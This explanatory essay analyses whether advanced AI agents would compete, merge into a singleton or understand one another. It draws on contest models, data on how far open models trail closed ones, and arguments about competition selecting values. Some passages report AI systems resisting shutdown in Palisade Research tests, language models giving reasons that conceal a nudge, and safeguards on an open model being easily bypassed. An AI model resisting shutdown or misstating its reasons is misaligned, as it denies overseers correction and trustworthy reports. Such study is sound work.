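# Would advanced agents keep competing, merge, or stay able to understand one another?

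## What are the possible outcomes, and how do they differ?

If many actors, above all artificial intelligence (AI) systems, became far more capable than people are today, they might go on competing for position. They might instead combine, or one of them might prevail, so that a single agent makes the decisions that matter most. Or they might stay separate and still understand each other well enough to strike bargains. Nobody can observe such a world yet, so the literature in philosophy, economics and AI research consists mostly of definitions, models and analogies with animals, firms and states.

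### Agents and their goals

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a firm, a state or an AI system. Theorists often describe an agent's goals with a utility function, a numerical scale of how good each outcome is for the agent, and assume that the agent picks the action with the highest average score. For example, suppose a program that ships parcels scores an on-time delivery at 10, a delivery one day late at 6 and a lost parcel at 0. A fast carrier delivers half its parcels on time and loses the other half, for an average of 5. A slow carrier always delivers a day late, which scores 6, so the program books the slow carrier. The scale only ranks choices, including choices between gambles, and implies nothing about feelings.

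Few real agents are this tidy. In the online essay *Paths to singleton*, Hoffman assumes that advanced AIs will behave as though they had utility functions, whether or not anyone builds them that way. Much of the argument about merging depends on the same assumption.

Goals can also refer to other agents. Suppose one AI wants as much hardware as possible and another wants more hardware than its neighbour has. Each can accept a deal that gives it ten more machines and its neighbour twenty. The AI with the absolute goal accepts, but the one with the relative goal refuses because it wants to protect its relative capability, meaning how much it can do compared with its rivals.

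AI systems differ from people in ways that affect all of these outcomes. Anyone with the hardware can copy a program exactly and quickly, which Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* lists among the most basic features of software. An AI that needs a deputy can therefore send a copy of itself, whereas a human ruler has to appoint someone with their own ambitions. Developers can edit an AI's goals, and an AI with access to its own workings might edit itself as part of a bargain. Outsiders can inspect its code and internal states. AI systems can also run at different speeds. Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be an Even Bigger Deal* considers simulated people who run thousands or millions of times faster than usual, or slower to save money. At a millionfold difference, one party experiences a year while the other experiences about half a minute.

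Copying also makes agents hard to count. In *How to Count AIs*, a law article, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, which could count as one agent or eighteen. They define an agent as an entity, or a collection of entities, that acts to bring about a fairly coherent set of goals. In their example, Anna always gets blamed for what her twin Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if both twins are happy whenever either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and the law has to treat them as one.

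By this test, identical copies can form one agent if each wants the user to get help, since any of them can do the job, but they are rivals if each wants to be the helper itself. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, in which models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that the machine held their only copy. They take this as a sign that some models extend their self-concern to copies. The inference is shaky because the same prompt also warned the model that it would never run again, and this starker wording may have caused the added resistance. Philosophers also disagree about what counts as a single AI. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) reviews proposals that count the underlying model, the running instance or the persona that the model adopts.

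### What each outcome means

A world is multipolar if it contains several independent agents and none can overrule all the others. Agents in such a world continue to compete as long as they keep spending effort on their standing relative to one another, for example on weapons that are useful only because a rival has them. They can still trade and form alliances, just as firms that buy from each other can compete for market share.

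The standard term for the single-agent outcome is "singleton", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach, while several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

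Bostrom sees several ways a singleton could form. One agency might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to stop everyone else from catching up, which amounts to conquest even without violence. Agents might instead agree to create a singleton because they need one to end arms races or solve some other global problem. A catastrophe could speed this up, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. Or all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures might come to hold the same basic values. Those values and their holders would then together count as the agency, without anyone having founded it.

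Bostrom's remaining route is a self-enforcing moral code, a rule under which followers give preferential treatment to other followers. In a made-up case, an agent loses 30 units by obeying the code and gains 1 unit from each existing follower's favour. Joining when there are 20 followers means a net loss of 10 units, but joining when there are 40 means a net gain of 10, and every further convert makes joining more attractive. The code therefore needs idealists until it has 30 followers, after which self-interest is enough for it to spread. This works only if followers can tell who really complies, so he makes feasible monitoring and enforcement a condition.

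Shared values look like a less secure route. Agents who agree about what is good can still disagree about the facts, or each wait for someone else to take on the burden of acting. Hoffman rules out these problems by assumption, treating agents with the same utility function as a single agent. Bostrom's definition requires more than agreement, because the agency must be able to suppress threats.

A singleton could contain an enormous variety of agents with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom's examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligent machine that guarantees security but is otherwise almost undetectable. According to the EA Forum's reference entry, humanity would have to behave roughly like a coherent agent to count as a singleton.

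A singleton also differs from a merger. Merging means two or more agents become one, perhaps by building a joint successor and handing it their assets. If two out of ten agents merge, nine remain and the world is still multipolar. An agent can also establish a singleton by conquest, without merging.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have tended to organise in ever larger units. He thinks a singleton could block harmful evolutionary pressures, but if it went bad, no healthier society would be left outside to overtake it or take in its refugees. He also expects surveillance and reliable lie detection to favour a singleton, and cryptography to hinder some kinds of singleton.

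It is not always clear what counts as a singleton. Hoffman's essay describes one as a single superintelligent agent that controls everything. In a comment on the essay, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt preferred to include "cooperative singletons", in which actors with different goals cooperate so fully that the world acts as a unit. Hoffman conceded that the line was hard to draw and offered two cases. In one, most AIs jointly design an oversight system that can take over any of them but does nothing except enforce their agreement. In the other, the AIs expand into empty space, trade when opportunities arise and never build an enforcer, because occasional fighting uses fewer resources. Bostrom's two powers distinguish these cases fairly well. The oversight system plausibly has both powers if its agreement covers enough, while no one among the loose traders has either.

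### Grades of comprehensibility

Agents are mutually comprehensible when they can model one another's beliefs, goals and reasons well enough to predict one another's behavior and bargain. Mutual comprehensibility comes in different degrees, which are easy to confuse.

The most modest form of understanding is predicting behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that people can often predict what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, even if it is purely mechanical. A chess player who knows nothing about a program's code can still foresee that it will defend its queen. Arbel and colleagues rely on this idea when they count agents by how they behave.

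An agent can predict what another will do without understanding why. If it does understand why, it can work out what the other would do in a new situation and find an offer that suits both. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) reports critics' worry that AI systems could become extremely reliable predictors and still be unable to give the reasons behind their conclusions. It cites 2023 experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which a language model, nudged towards a wrong answer, often gave a logical-sounding argument for that answer without mentioning the nudge. Those models are old now, but any agent's stated reason may differ from the one that actually led to its action.

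Verifying the goals of an agent that has a motive to mislead requires transparency, meaning that others can inspect its workings. In the talk *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) raises the possibility that AIs will monitor each other by reading internal states directly, and will then gain little from deception or defection. The result would be a very cooperative world with little use for the human habits that exist to deter cheating.

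The grades are not strictly ordered. An inspector might confirm, for example, that an AI cannot launch an attack without a partner's key, yet have no idea how it thinks about anything else. Confirming one such fact would be enough for many bargains.

### How the outcomes combine

The outcomes concern different things. "Singleton" refers to how many agencies there are at the top, "competition" to how agents relate, and "comprehensibility" to what they know of each other. Any answer on one of these points is compatible with any answer on the others, as the invented examples below illustrate.

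| Agencies at the top | How agents relate | Do they understand each other? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several | Compete | Yes | Rival AIs that forecast each other's moves and still race for the same energy |
| Several | Compete | No | Rival AIs that misread each other's defences as preparations for attack |
| Several | Cooperate | Yes | AIs that trade under a treaty and open their code to inspection |
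| Several | Cooperate | No | Alien minds that swap goods at a fixed rate and know nothing else of each other |
| One | Members compete | Yes | Parties in a democratic world republic |
| One | Members compete | No | Unlike minds that vie for resources while a minimal enforcer prevents war |
| One | Members cooperate | Yes | Copies of one AI that share memories and goals |
| One | Members cooperate | No | Specialised parts of one large mind that follow common rules but cannot follow each other's thinking |

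The first row matters most for what follows because it is easy to overlook that rivals can understand each other. Two agents may compete precisely because each correctly sees that the other wants the same thing.

One outcome can also lead to another. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario that starts with a close race, in which two American companies trail the leader by only a month. It ends with three AIs with different goals agreeing to divide space 50, 25 and 25 percent. Together they design another AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal. The three remain separate and keep their own goals, but a single enforcer oversees them, much as in Hoffman's oversight system. The verification problem also recurs: when Consensus-1 first runs on most of the world's AI chips, the three are fairly but not entirely confident that they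 have built the agreement into its goals. Over the following decades, the design proves sound and each AI gets its share. The scenario illustrates a possible outcome but is not evidence that it is likely, and one member of the project comments that the events feel a bit too fast and too optimistic.

### One dominant AI or many

Much of the current debate considers only the number of agents. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, contrasts a future in which one AI controls everything with a future in which many AIs of roughly equivalent power coexist for a long time. He divides the second case in two. In an "AI-oligopoly" there are only a handful of AIs, and game theory can model them individually. In a "fully diluted" world there are so many that the population models of economics and evolution fit better. If one AI will rule, its goals determine everything and its makers get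 a single attempt at setting them. With many AIs, developers can learn from flawed early systems, but competition may weaken any AI that uses resources for something other than growth.

Millidge thinks which world arises depends largely on how the leader's head start compares with the time AI takes to double its capability by improving itself. In a simple model where everyone's capability doubles every *T* months, a leader who is *L* months ahead stays 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable as the runner-up. A three-month lead makes the leader 8 times as capable if capability doubles every month, but only about 1.4 times as capable if it doubles every six months.

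Millidge leans weakly towards the slower case. In January 2026, he estimated that training a successor model takes three to six months, and he thought the evidence so far showed diminishing returns to added resources. But he admits that an AI able to learn new skills without retraining could improve much faster.

Even an eightfold advantage might not be decisive, because ten rivals of strength 1 outweigh a leader of strength 8 if they act together. Millidge expects such coalitions, based on multiplayer strategy games in which players gang up on whoever pulls ahead. He acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect because those games are usually zero-sum and the players care only about winning, whereas real agents may want things other than relative power and could agree to share resources in proportion to their strength.

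Millidge observes that the one-AI view prevailed when OpenAI was years ahead of its competitors, and that more people now argue for many AIs, or just assume them, because several laboratories are close together. He adds that this is poor evidence for many AIs, since the one-AI view also predicts a close race until somebody wins. Singer and Garzino Demo see less of a shift, because benchmarks still rank single models and companies still plan for one general intelligence. They argue that breakthroughs will come from diverse teams of AIs, but this is a claim about who does the research, and a singleton could employ such a team as easily as a firm could.

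In his 2025 talk, Millidge suggests that a singleton becomes more likely over time because it is a fixed point, meaning that a multipolar world can turn into a singleton but a singleton cannot turn back. If the chance of one forming were 1 percent per century, the total chance would reach about 63 percent after a hundred centuries. But if the chance per century started at 1 percent and then halved every century, as it might once agents had settled into strong defensive positions, the total would never reach 2 percent. The argument also holds only if singletons last. Bostrom says only that one might be perpetually stable, given good enough security technology, and Millidge himself mentions slime moulds, whose cells join into one body to reproduce and then separate.

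## When does being ahead of others matter more than being capable?

Some benefits of capability do not depend on what anyone else can do. If an AI finds a way to make steel with less energy, the method saves the same amount of energy however capable its rivals are. Other benefits go only to whoever is ahead. A trading program that spots an underpriced share within a millisecond earns nothing if another program spots it in half that time. An agent will care more about its lead than about its skill when most of what it wants can be gained only by outdoing others.

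### Why an agent might care about rank

The simplest case is when rivals want the same limited thing. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for things that stay scarce however rich a society becomes, such as a secluded house by a lake or a job at the top of an organisation. If more applicants for top jobs get a second degree, employers start asking for one, and the applicants end up ranked in the same order after years of extra study. Hirsch compared this to a crowd in which one spectator can see better by standing on tiptoe, but nobody sees better if everyone does it.

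Advanced agents could compete in this way for energy, raw materials or territory. Whether they would depends on how much is available and how much they want. For example, two AIs that can reach a thousand unclaimed stars but have a use for only ten have no reason to fight over them.

Robert Frank, another economist, studied how one party's advance harms others by lowering their rank. His example in *The Darwin Economy* (2011) is the antlers of bull elk. Large antlers help a bull win fights against other bulls, and so win mates, but they also slow him down when wolves chase him through trees. If every bull's antlers shrank by half, the same bulls would win and more bulls would escape the wolves, but a bull whose antlers alone shrank would lose his fights.

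Even an agent that wants nothing its neighbours have has a reason to care about rank, because a much stronger neighbour could take what it owns. Ten missiles may deter a rival that also has ten, but be useless against one that has a thousand and can shoot down the ten. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis described how the steps a state takes to protect itself often make other states less safe, so they arm in turn. Two states that only want to be left alone can end up in an arms race. The same reasoning applies to agents with almost any goal, since an agent that loses its resources usually cannot pursue its goal.

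An agent may also value rank for its own sake. In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people at a Harvard school to choose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose the lower income and higher rank. Far fewer made the equivalent choice about holiday time, so the taste for rank seems to vary even within one person. The question was hypothetical, and people might choose differently with real money. An AI need not have this taste, but it could plausibly pick it up from human writing or from training in competitive games.

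### Arms races in nature

In *A New Evolutionary Law* (1973), Leigh Van Valen used fossils to plot how long the members of various groups of organisms had survived. Within a group, a lineage's chance of dying out in the next million years was roughly the same no matter how long it had already lasted. If adaptation made lineages better at surviving, older ones should have died out less often. Van Valen proposed that predators, parasites and competitors adapt too, which cancels the gains. He called this the Red Queen's hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

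The fossil pattern is weaker evidence for an evolutionary race than it looks, because changes in climate or sea level would also produce a constant risk of extinction if they struck old and new lineages equally often.

In *Arms Races between and within Species* (1979), Richard Dawkins and John Krebs pointed out that the two sides of an evolutionary arms race often have different amounts at stake. If a fox catches a rabbit, the rabbit loses its life, but if the rabbit escapes, the fox loses only its dinner. A gene for slowness is therefore more damaging to a rabbit than to a fox, so selection for speed is stronger in rabbits. Dawkins and Krebs called this the life-dinner principle. They also wrote that a race may end when one side goes extinct, or when both sides reach a point where being slightly faster would lose them more food or offspring than it gained.

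Foxes and rabbits cannot agree to slow down. Agents that plan ahead could at least foresee the wasted effort, but a simple model shows why foresight may not be enough to prevent it.

### The two-galaxy contest

Economists study this kind of spending with contests, games in which each party's share of a prize depends on its spending relative to the others' spending. Suppose players A and B each own half of one galaxy, and a second galaxy is up for grabs. Each player can use up some of its half on the race for the second. A player's share of the second galaxy equals its share of the total spending, and if neither spends anything they split it evenly. If A spends *cA* and B spends *cB*, A ends with

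0.5 − *cA* + *cA*/(*cA* + *cB*)

galaxies. The first two terms are what A has left of its original half, and the last is what it wins.

If neither player races, each keeps its 0.5 and receives another 0.5, for a total of 1.0. But A could instead spend a thousandth of a galaxy, become the only spender, take the whole prize and end up with almost 1.5. B has the same incentive, so the peaceful split does not last without some way to enforce it.

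A gains from spending slightly more as long as its share grows by more than the extra amount spent. Its share grows at a rate of *cB*/(*cA* + *cB*)² per unit spent, so A should keep spending until this rate falls to 1. Because the players are identical, they settle on the same amount *c*, which means *c*/(2*c*)² = 1/(4*c*) = 1, so *c* = 0.25. Each player spends a quarter of a galaxy, wins half of the second galaxy and ends with 0.5 − 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75.

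This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. If B spends 0.25, A does worse by spending 0.1, which leaves it with about 0.69, or 0.4, which leaves it with about 0.72, than by also spending 0.25. Together, the players destroy half a galaxy to get the same shares they would have had if neither had spent anything.

Total waste grows with the number of rivals. When *n* identical players compete for a prize of size 1, each spends (*n* − 1)/*n*², for a total of (*n* − 1)/*n*. Two players together spend half the prize's value, ten spend 90 percent and a hundred spend 99 percent. Each player spends less as the field grows, because its share of the prize also shrinks. With ten players, each spends 0.09 to get a tenth of the prize, for a net gain of 0.01.

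In these examples, a player who spends 10 percent more than a single rival wins only 52 percent of the prize. A small lead is often worth more than that. For example, the faster of two trading programs gets the whole profit. A standard way to allow for this, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980, is to raise each player's spending to a power *r* before working out the shares. In the two-galaxy case, each player then spends *r*/4, for values of *r* up to 2.

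| Power *r* | Share won by spending 10% more | Each player spends | Each player ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.2% | 0.025 | 0.975 |
| 1 | 52.4% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 54.8% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At a power of 2, both players use up everything they started with, and the prize only replaces what they lost. The same can happen if whichever player spends more takes the entire prize. If B stakes its whole half-galaxy, A can do no better on average than to match it for an even chance of winning.

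The reason for racing also changes the result. Suppose each player cares only about the difference between its own total and its rival's. Extra spending now helps a player twice, by raising its own share and by lowering its rival's. With *r* back at 1, each player spends 0.5, which again uses up all it owns. But the difference between their totals is zero whether both race or neither does, so by their own standard they lose nothing by racing. A truce would therefore not help them, although it would leave players who race only to get more resources 0.25 of a galaxy better off each.

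Rivals spend less when they are unequal, so spending should be heaviest when they are close. If each unit that A spends has the effect of eight units of B's, in equilibrium both spend just under 0.1 and A wins eight-ninths of the prize. Both spend little because B has little hope of catching up and A needs little effort to stay ahead. If A's advantage is only twofold, both spend about 0.22, nearly as much as equals do.

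The model leaves out a lot by assuming that the players meet once, cannot make agreements and get nothing from their spending except a share of the prize. Real races often have useful by-products. Military research produced radar, for example, and an AI that improves itself to beat a rival can also use the improvement to make steel. Whether spending more would win a larger share of space is a separate question about physics.

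### When the incentive fades

Extra capability sometimes stops being useful. Two competent players of noughts and crosses always draw, and a superintelligence could do no better against either. Commercial customers can also reach a point where extra capability is of little use to them, but not all do. *The Power Game* (2026), a draft paper that models two AI laboratories choosing how much to spend on training, distinguishes households from producers. Households have a fairly fixed list of jobs for an AI, and once it does them reliably they will not pay much for further improvement. Producers, however, can give a more reliable AI longer jobs.

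Suppose an AI's chance of getting each step of a job right rises from 99 to 99.9 percent. Someone who asks it one-step questions will barely notice. But on a project with 500 steps that all have to go right, the chance of success rises from under 1 percent to about 61 percent. A market that looks saturated to most users can therefore still reward whoever is slightly ahead.

An agent's goals may also be modest. Suppose an AI wants only to keep an archive of human music safe, and 0.4 of a galaxy is more than enough for this. In the two-galaxy contest, it has no reason to compete for the second galaxy because it already owns 0.5. Its rival can take the second galaxy with very little effort and end up with almost 1.5, which is almost three times what the first AI has. If the rival can attack, the first AI has to compete for security, even though its goals gave it no reason to. A single ambitious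 agent could in this way force any number of agents with modest goals to compete.

How much a lead matters depends largely on how easily agents can defend what they hold. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the example of North Korea, whose economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's. It has far more than a twentieth of the political influence because it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul. If defence is this strong, a rival needs an enormous lead before conquest becomes attractive, so the weaker party can safely fall some way behind. Technology could also make conquest easier. In another of Assadi's examples, a country that alone learns to block nuclear missiles might be able to conquer the world without becoming any richer.

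Distance may make defence easier than attack in space. If it does, each star or galaxy could govern itself without much fear of its neighbours, according to Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*. Nobody has been able to test whether defence would be easier.

Even perfect defences would protect only what agents already hold. In the two-galaxy contest, each player's original half is completely safe from attack, but each still burns half of it competing for the second galaxy, which has no owner. Strong defences could even make such a race worse, because arriving first is worth more if whoever does so can never be dislodged. The incentive to race should be weakest once agents have divided up everything within reach and can defend it.

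### Do leads grow or shrink?

If two agents grow at the same rate, the leader's relative advantage stays the same even as the absolute gap widens. Suppose one agent starts with 100 units of resources and another with 80, and both grow by 10 percent a year. After fifty years they have about 11,700 and 9,400. The gap has widened from 20 units to more than 2,300, but the leader is still 1.25 times as large as the follower, so it has the same advantage as before in a contest where shares depend on relative spending.

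A small difference in growth rates can produce an overwhelming lead if it lasts. If two agents start out equal and one grows at 3 percent a year while the other grows at 2 percent, the first will be 2.7 times as large as the second after a century and about 130 times as large after five centuries. An agent that stops growing falls behind even faster, since a rival growing at 2 percent a year will be about seven times as large after a century. Assadi notes that a long stagnation in some countries could let those that kept growing conquer them.

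The main historical case is Britain. According to Assadi, the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 percent to about 15 percent and turned it from a politically marginal country into a leading one. He suggests that a similar acceleration today could take a country from 15 percent of world output, roughly the share he attributes to the United States or China, to perhaps 95 percent.

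The comparison does not quite support that figure. Britain's rise from 1 to 15 percent of world output means that its output grew by a factor about 17 times that of the rest of the world. If this took 150 years, Britain only had to grow about 2 percentage points a year faster. The same relative growth would take a country from 15 percent to about 75 percent. Reaching 95 percent would require a growth factor more than 100 times that of the rest of the world. The starting figures are also uncertain. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated Britain's share at about 3 percent in 1700 and 9 percent in 1870. The same relative growth would take a country with 15 percent today to less than 40 percent.

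Britain's lead did not last, either. Other countries bought or copied its machines, hired its engineers and later overtook it. Followers often grow faster than leaders because imitating a discovery is easier than making it. Assadi also allows that several countries might speed up at nearly the same time, leaving the balance of power roughly unchanged. A leader keeps pulling away only if its advantage compounds faster than others can copy it. This might happen if an AI did most of the work of improving itself and its owner kept the results secret.

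### Present gaps between AI models

Researchers track something like this race by comparing closed AI models, which companies run on their own machines, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. For each open model, they look up when the best closed model first reached the same score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) makes this comparison for public releases since May 2024. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

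The lag shrinks when a new open-weight model comes out, then grows by a day every day until the next one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in early November. Lags at release show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025 and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives similar averages of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

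In some areas, followers are further behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that lag for hacking and related skills in October 2026. Earlier in the year, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the cyber gap at four to seven months, depending on the length of the task, and its internal tests of other open models had shown six to ten. The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on those with secret questions. One possible reason is that some developers train their models, deliberately or not, on questions like the public ones.

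All of these figures compare open models with closed ones, not the leading company with its nearest rival. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows closed models in the top four places of one widely used index on 1 September and open models in the next four, so the runner-up was closer to the leader than any open model was. But a laboratory may have stronger unreleased models, so its true lead could be longer than public scores suggest.

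We can learn little about power from a lag in months until we convert it into a ratio. Mozilla estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind in the length of task they can complete half the time, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. The best closed models can therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. It is a big assumption that this ratio is also the leader's advantage per unit of spending in the two-galaxy contest. If it is, each side would spend about 0.23, compared with 0.25 if they were equal, so a lead of this size would hardly discourage the follower.

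Mozilla also estimates that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models, faster than for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Similar forecasts have a poor record so far. Dborin, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, plotted how long open models took to match closed ones and predicted that an open model would reach the frontier on that date. On that same day, Raschka measured that open models were 93 days behind. The newsletter Interconnects says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. This resembles Van Valen's idea that species all improve quickly while their order stays much the same.

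A lead of a few months can still be useful. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu also had strong abilities of this kind, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but American government testers also published an assessment of the model's cyber abilities that month. GLM-5.3 could be dangerous without being the best model in the world, because it only had to be better than the defences of whatever software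 its users chose to attack. The defenders' head start was therefore valuable to the extent that they had repaired that software in time.

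## Would competition decide what agents value?

Competition can change which goals are common in a population of agents, even if no individual agent's goals change. If agents with certain goals gain resources or copy themselves faster than others, they make up a growing share of the population. This process, called selection, might eventually shape advanced agents' values more than the intentions of whoever built the first ones.

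### Selection among agents that copy themselves

For selection to work, agents have to differ in ways that affect their growth, and their successors have to resemble them. AI systems could easily meet both conditions. An AI that spends half its income on poetry has less left for new hardware, and a copy of a program inherits everything from the original.

Small differences in growth compound for types of agent just as they do for individual rivals. If two types start at the same size, but one grows 1 percentage point a year more slowly because it spends resources on art, its size relative to the other after *t* years of continuous compounding is e^(−0.01*t*). After 1,000 years, that is about 1/22,000.

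A rare type of agent with a small advantage in copying can soon become common. Suppose one agent in a million belongs to a type that gains 1 percent on the others in each round of copying. After about 1,400 rounds, that type makes up half the population. This takes about 35,000 years if each round lasts 25 years, like a human generation, but less than four years for programs that copy themselves once a day.

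Natural selection has not yet adapted people to modern life. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom points out that anyone who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to a sperm or egg bank, yet few people do. Humans also reproduce slowly, so economies have been able to grow faster than populations, raising average incomes. Uploads, human minds that run as software after a detailed brain scan, could double in number within days. Without limits on copying, their numbers would outgrow any economy, even one expanding into space at the speed of light. Average income would fall until uploads could barely pay for the hardware they run on and had nothing left to spend on art.

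### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom describes two ways such competition could remove what people care about. In the first, "The Mindless Outsourcers", engineers learn to separate a mind's skills into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload can then rent the best arithmetic module instead of maintaining its own, then a language module, and finally an executive module that reads its goals and manages its affairs. Uploads that prefer to do their own thinking earn less and are gradually outcompeted. The result could be a rich and technically brilliant economy in which nobody is conscious, so nobody benefits from the wealth.

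Outsourcing might not go this far. An arithmetic module may work well only with a language module designed to fit it, so the most efficient unit could be a whole mind. Firms keep work in-house for a similar reason. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that buying everything from outsiders adds costs, such as those of finding suppliers and negotiating contracts. But Bostrom sees no reason to assume that the most efficient bundle of skills would resemble a human mind, which evolved in a brain that nobody could copy or rewire.

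Consciousness might also be hard for competition to remove. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats it as an open question whether any agent that can model itself and its surroundings well enough is conscious. If so, intelligent agents that survived even the harshest competition would still be conscious.

In Bostrom's second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers are conscious but have lost most of what makes life worthwhile. People enjoy jokes, music, friendship and sport partly because these tastes helped their ancestors survive and have children. Future conditions might instead favour agents that work without a break on tiny improvements to some measure of output. Agents that took time off for fun would then become rarer with every round of copying.

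Play could survive if it advertised qualities that are otherwise hard to see, as a peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to carry it. Bostrom doubts that this would preserve much play. Many displays in nature exist to attract mates, which uploads would not need. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly might also certify its abilities using fewer resources than any display. Some displays are just destructive. Chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, competed for prestige by publicly destroying large amounts of their own wealth.

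The losers in these scenarios might not die out. Bostrom distinguishes two senses of "outcompeted". In one, the faster-growing agents take the others' resources until the others disappear. In the other, the slower agents survive, perhaps in growing numbers, but own an ever smaller share of the total. Suppose one type grows at 1 percent a year and another at 2 percent, both starting with one unit of wealth. After 1,000 years of continuous growth, the slower type has about 22,000 units and the faster has about 485 million, so the slower type owns less than 0.005 percent of the total.

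Bostrom considers this a disaster too, because the faster agents would use up space, matter and sunlight that could have supported better lives. That judgment assumes the goal is to have as many good lives as possible. An agent that only wanted its own community to flourish might be satisfied with this outcome, as long as nobody could take its property.

### What the remedies require

Bostrom calls agents that keep consciousness and worthwhile activities "eudaemonic", from a Greek word for flourishing. If competition works against them, he sees only two remedies. Society could stop more competitive types from arising, or change conditions so that eudaemonic agents do well.

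Accurate copying alone would not prevent this. Software can check that a copy is identical to the original before anyone runs it, which should stop random mutations. But an identical copy can still change as it learns, upgrades its abilities or connects to modules from other minds. To rule out every unwelcome surprise, a society might have to ban experiments and self-improvement. Even a ban would fail if the original population included some people who would happily give up leisure to multiply, because accurate copying would preserve their preferences too. Bostrom thinks the original population would surely include such people.

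Alternatively, a government could tax outsourcing and use the money to support eudaemonic agents. Modules would still do the jobs where they save the most, and eudaemonic agents would keep enough resources to thrive. The government could leave harmless types of agent alone, and some of these might even make everyone richer.

Such a tax works only if it applies everywhere. Half of a society's wealth might belong to workaholics who grow at 3 percent a year and half to eudaemonic agents who grow at 2 percent. If the tax moves half a percentage point of growth from the workaholics to the eudaemonic agents, both grow at 2.5 percent and their shares stay equal. But a neighbouring society of untaxed workaholics still grows at 3 percent. If the two societies start at the same size, the taxed one is 1/148 the size of its neighbour after 1,000 years of continuous growth. Bostrom concludes that only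 a singleton could control evolution, because selection among societies would undo whatever a single society achieved. Leaders who saw this coming might abandon the tax before their neighbour overtook them.

People who value eudaemonic lives could also pay for them without any government, as they now pay for holidays. Bostrom doubts they would pay enough. Even if a million people want such lives to continue, each may leave the others to pay. Their values may change over time. More productive rivals might rob them, openly or by influencing the law.

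In a general war over resources, however, some eudaemonic agents might be on the winning side. Bostrom suggests that advanced agents could make permanent commitments to an alliance, perhaps by letting their allies scan their minds or control their motives. The winners could then never turn on one another. But an alliance this stable, with no outside rivals, would itself be a singleton, so Bostrom thinks it would be safer to create a singleton without fighting a war first.

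He also warns that a singleton could become a permanent global tyranny. He does not claim that either bleak scenario is the default. His argument against local control is weaker if defence is easy, because a society 1/148 the size of its neighbour could then keep its territory and way of life. Strong defences are one way separate agents might avoid what Assadi calls an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen.

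### Copying the winner's strategy

Agents can delay spending resources on their values. An AI that loves music could reinvest everything for 1,000 years, as a workaholic would, and hold its concerts afterwards. If spending on concerts from the start would have slowed its growth by 1 percentage point a year, waiting would leave it with 22,000 times as much to spend.

In 2019, the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the general idea the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that an agent with good values can copy any plan that an agent with bad values uses to gain influence. If agents with good values start with 30 percent of the world's resources, they should therefore end up with about 30 percent. The name comes from a proof that the second player in games such as noughts and crosses can't have a sure way to win. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening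 move and then follow the same plan. An extra mark is never a disadvantage, so both players would win, which is impossible.

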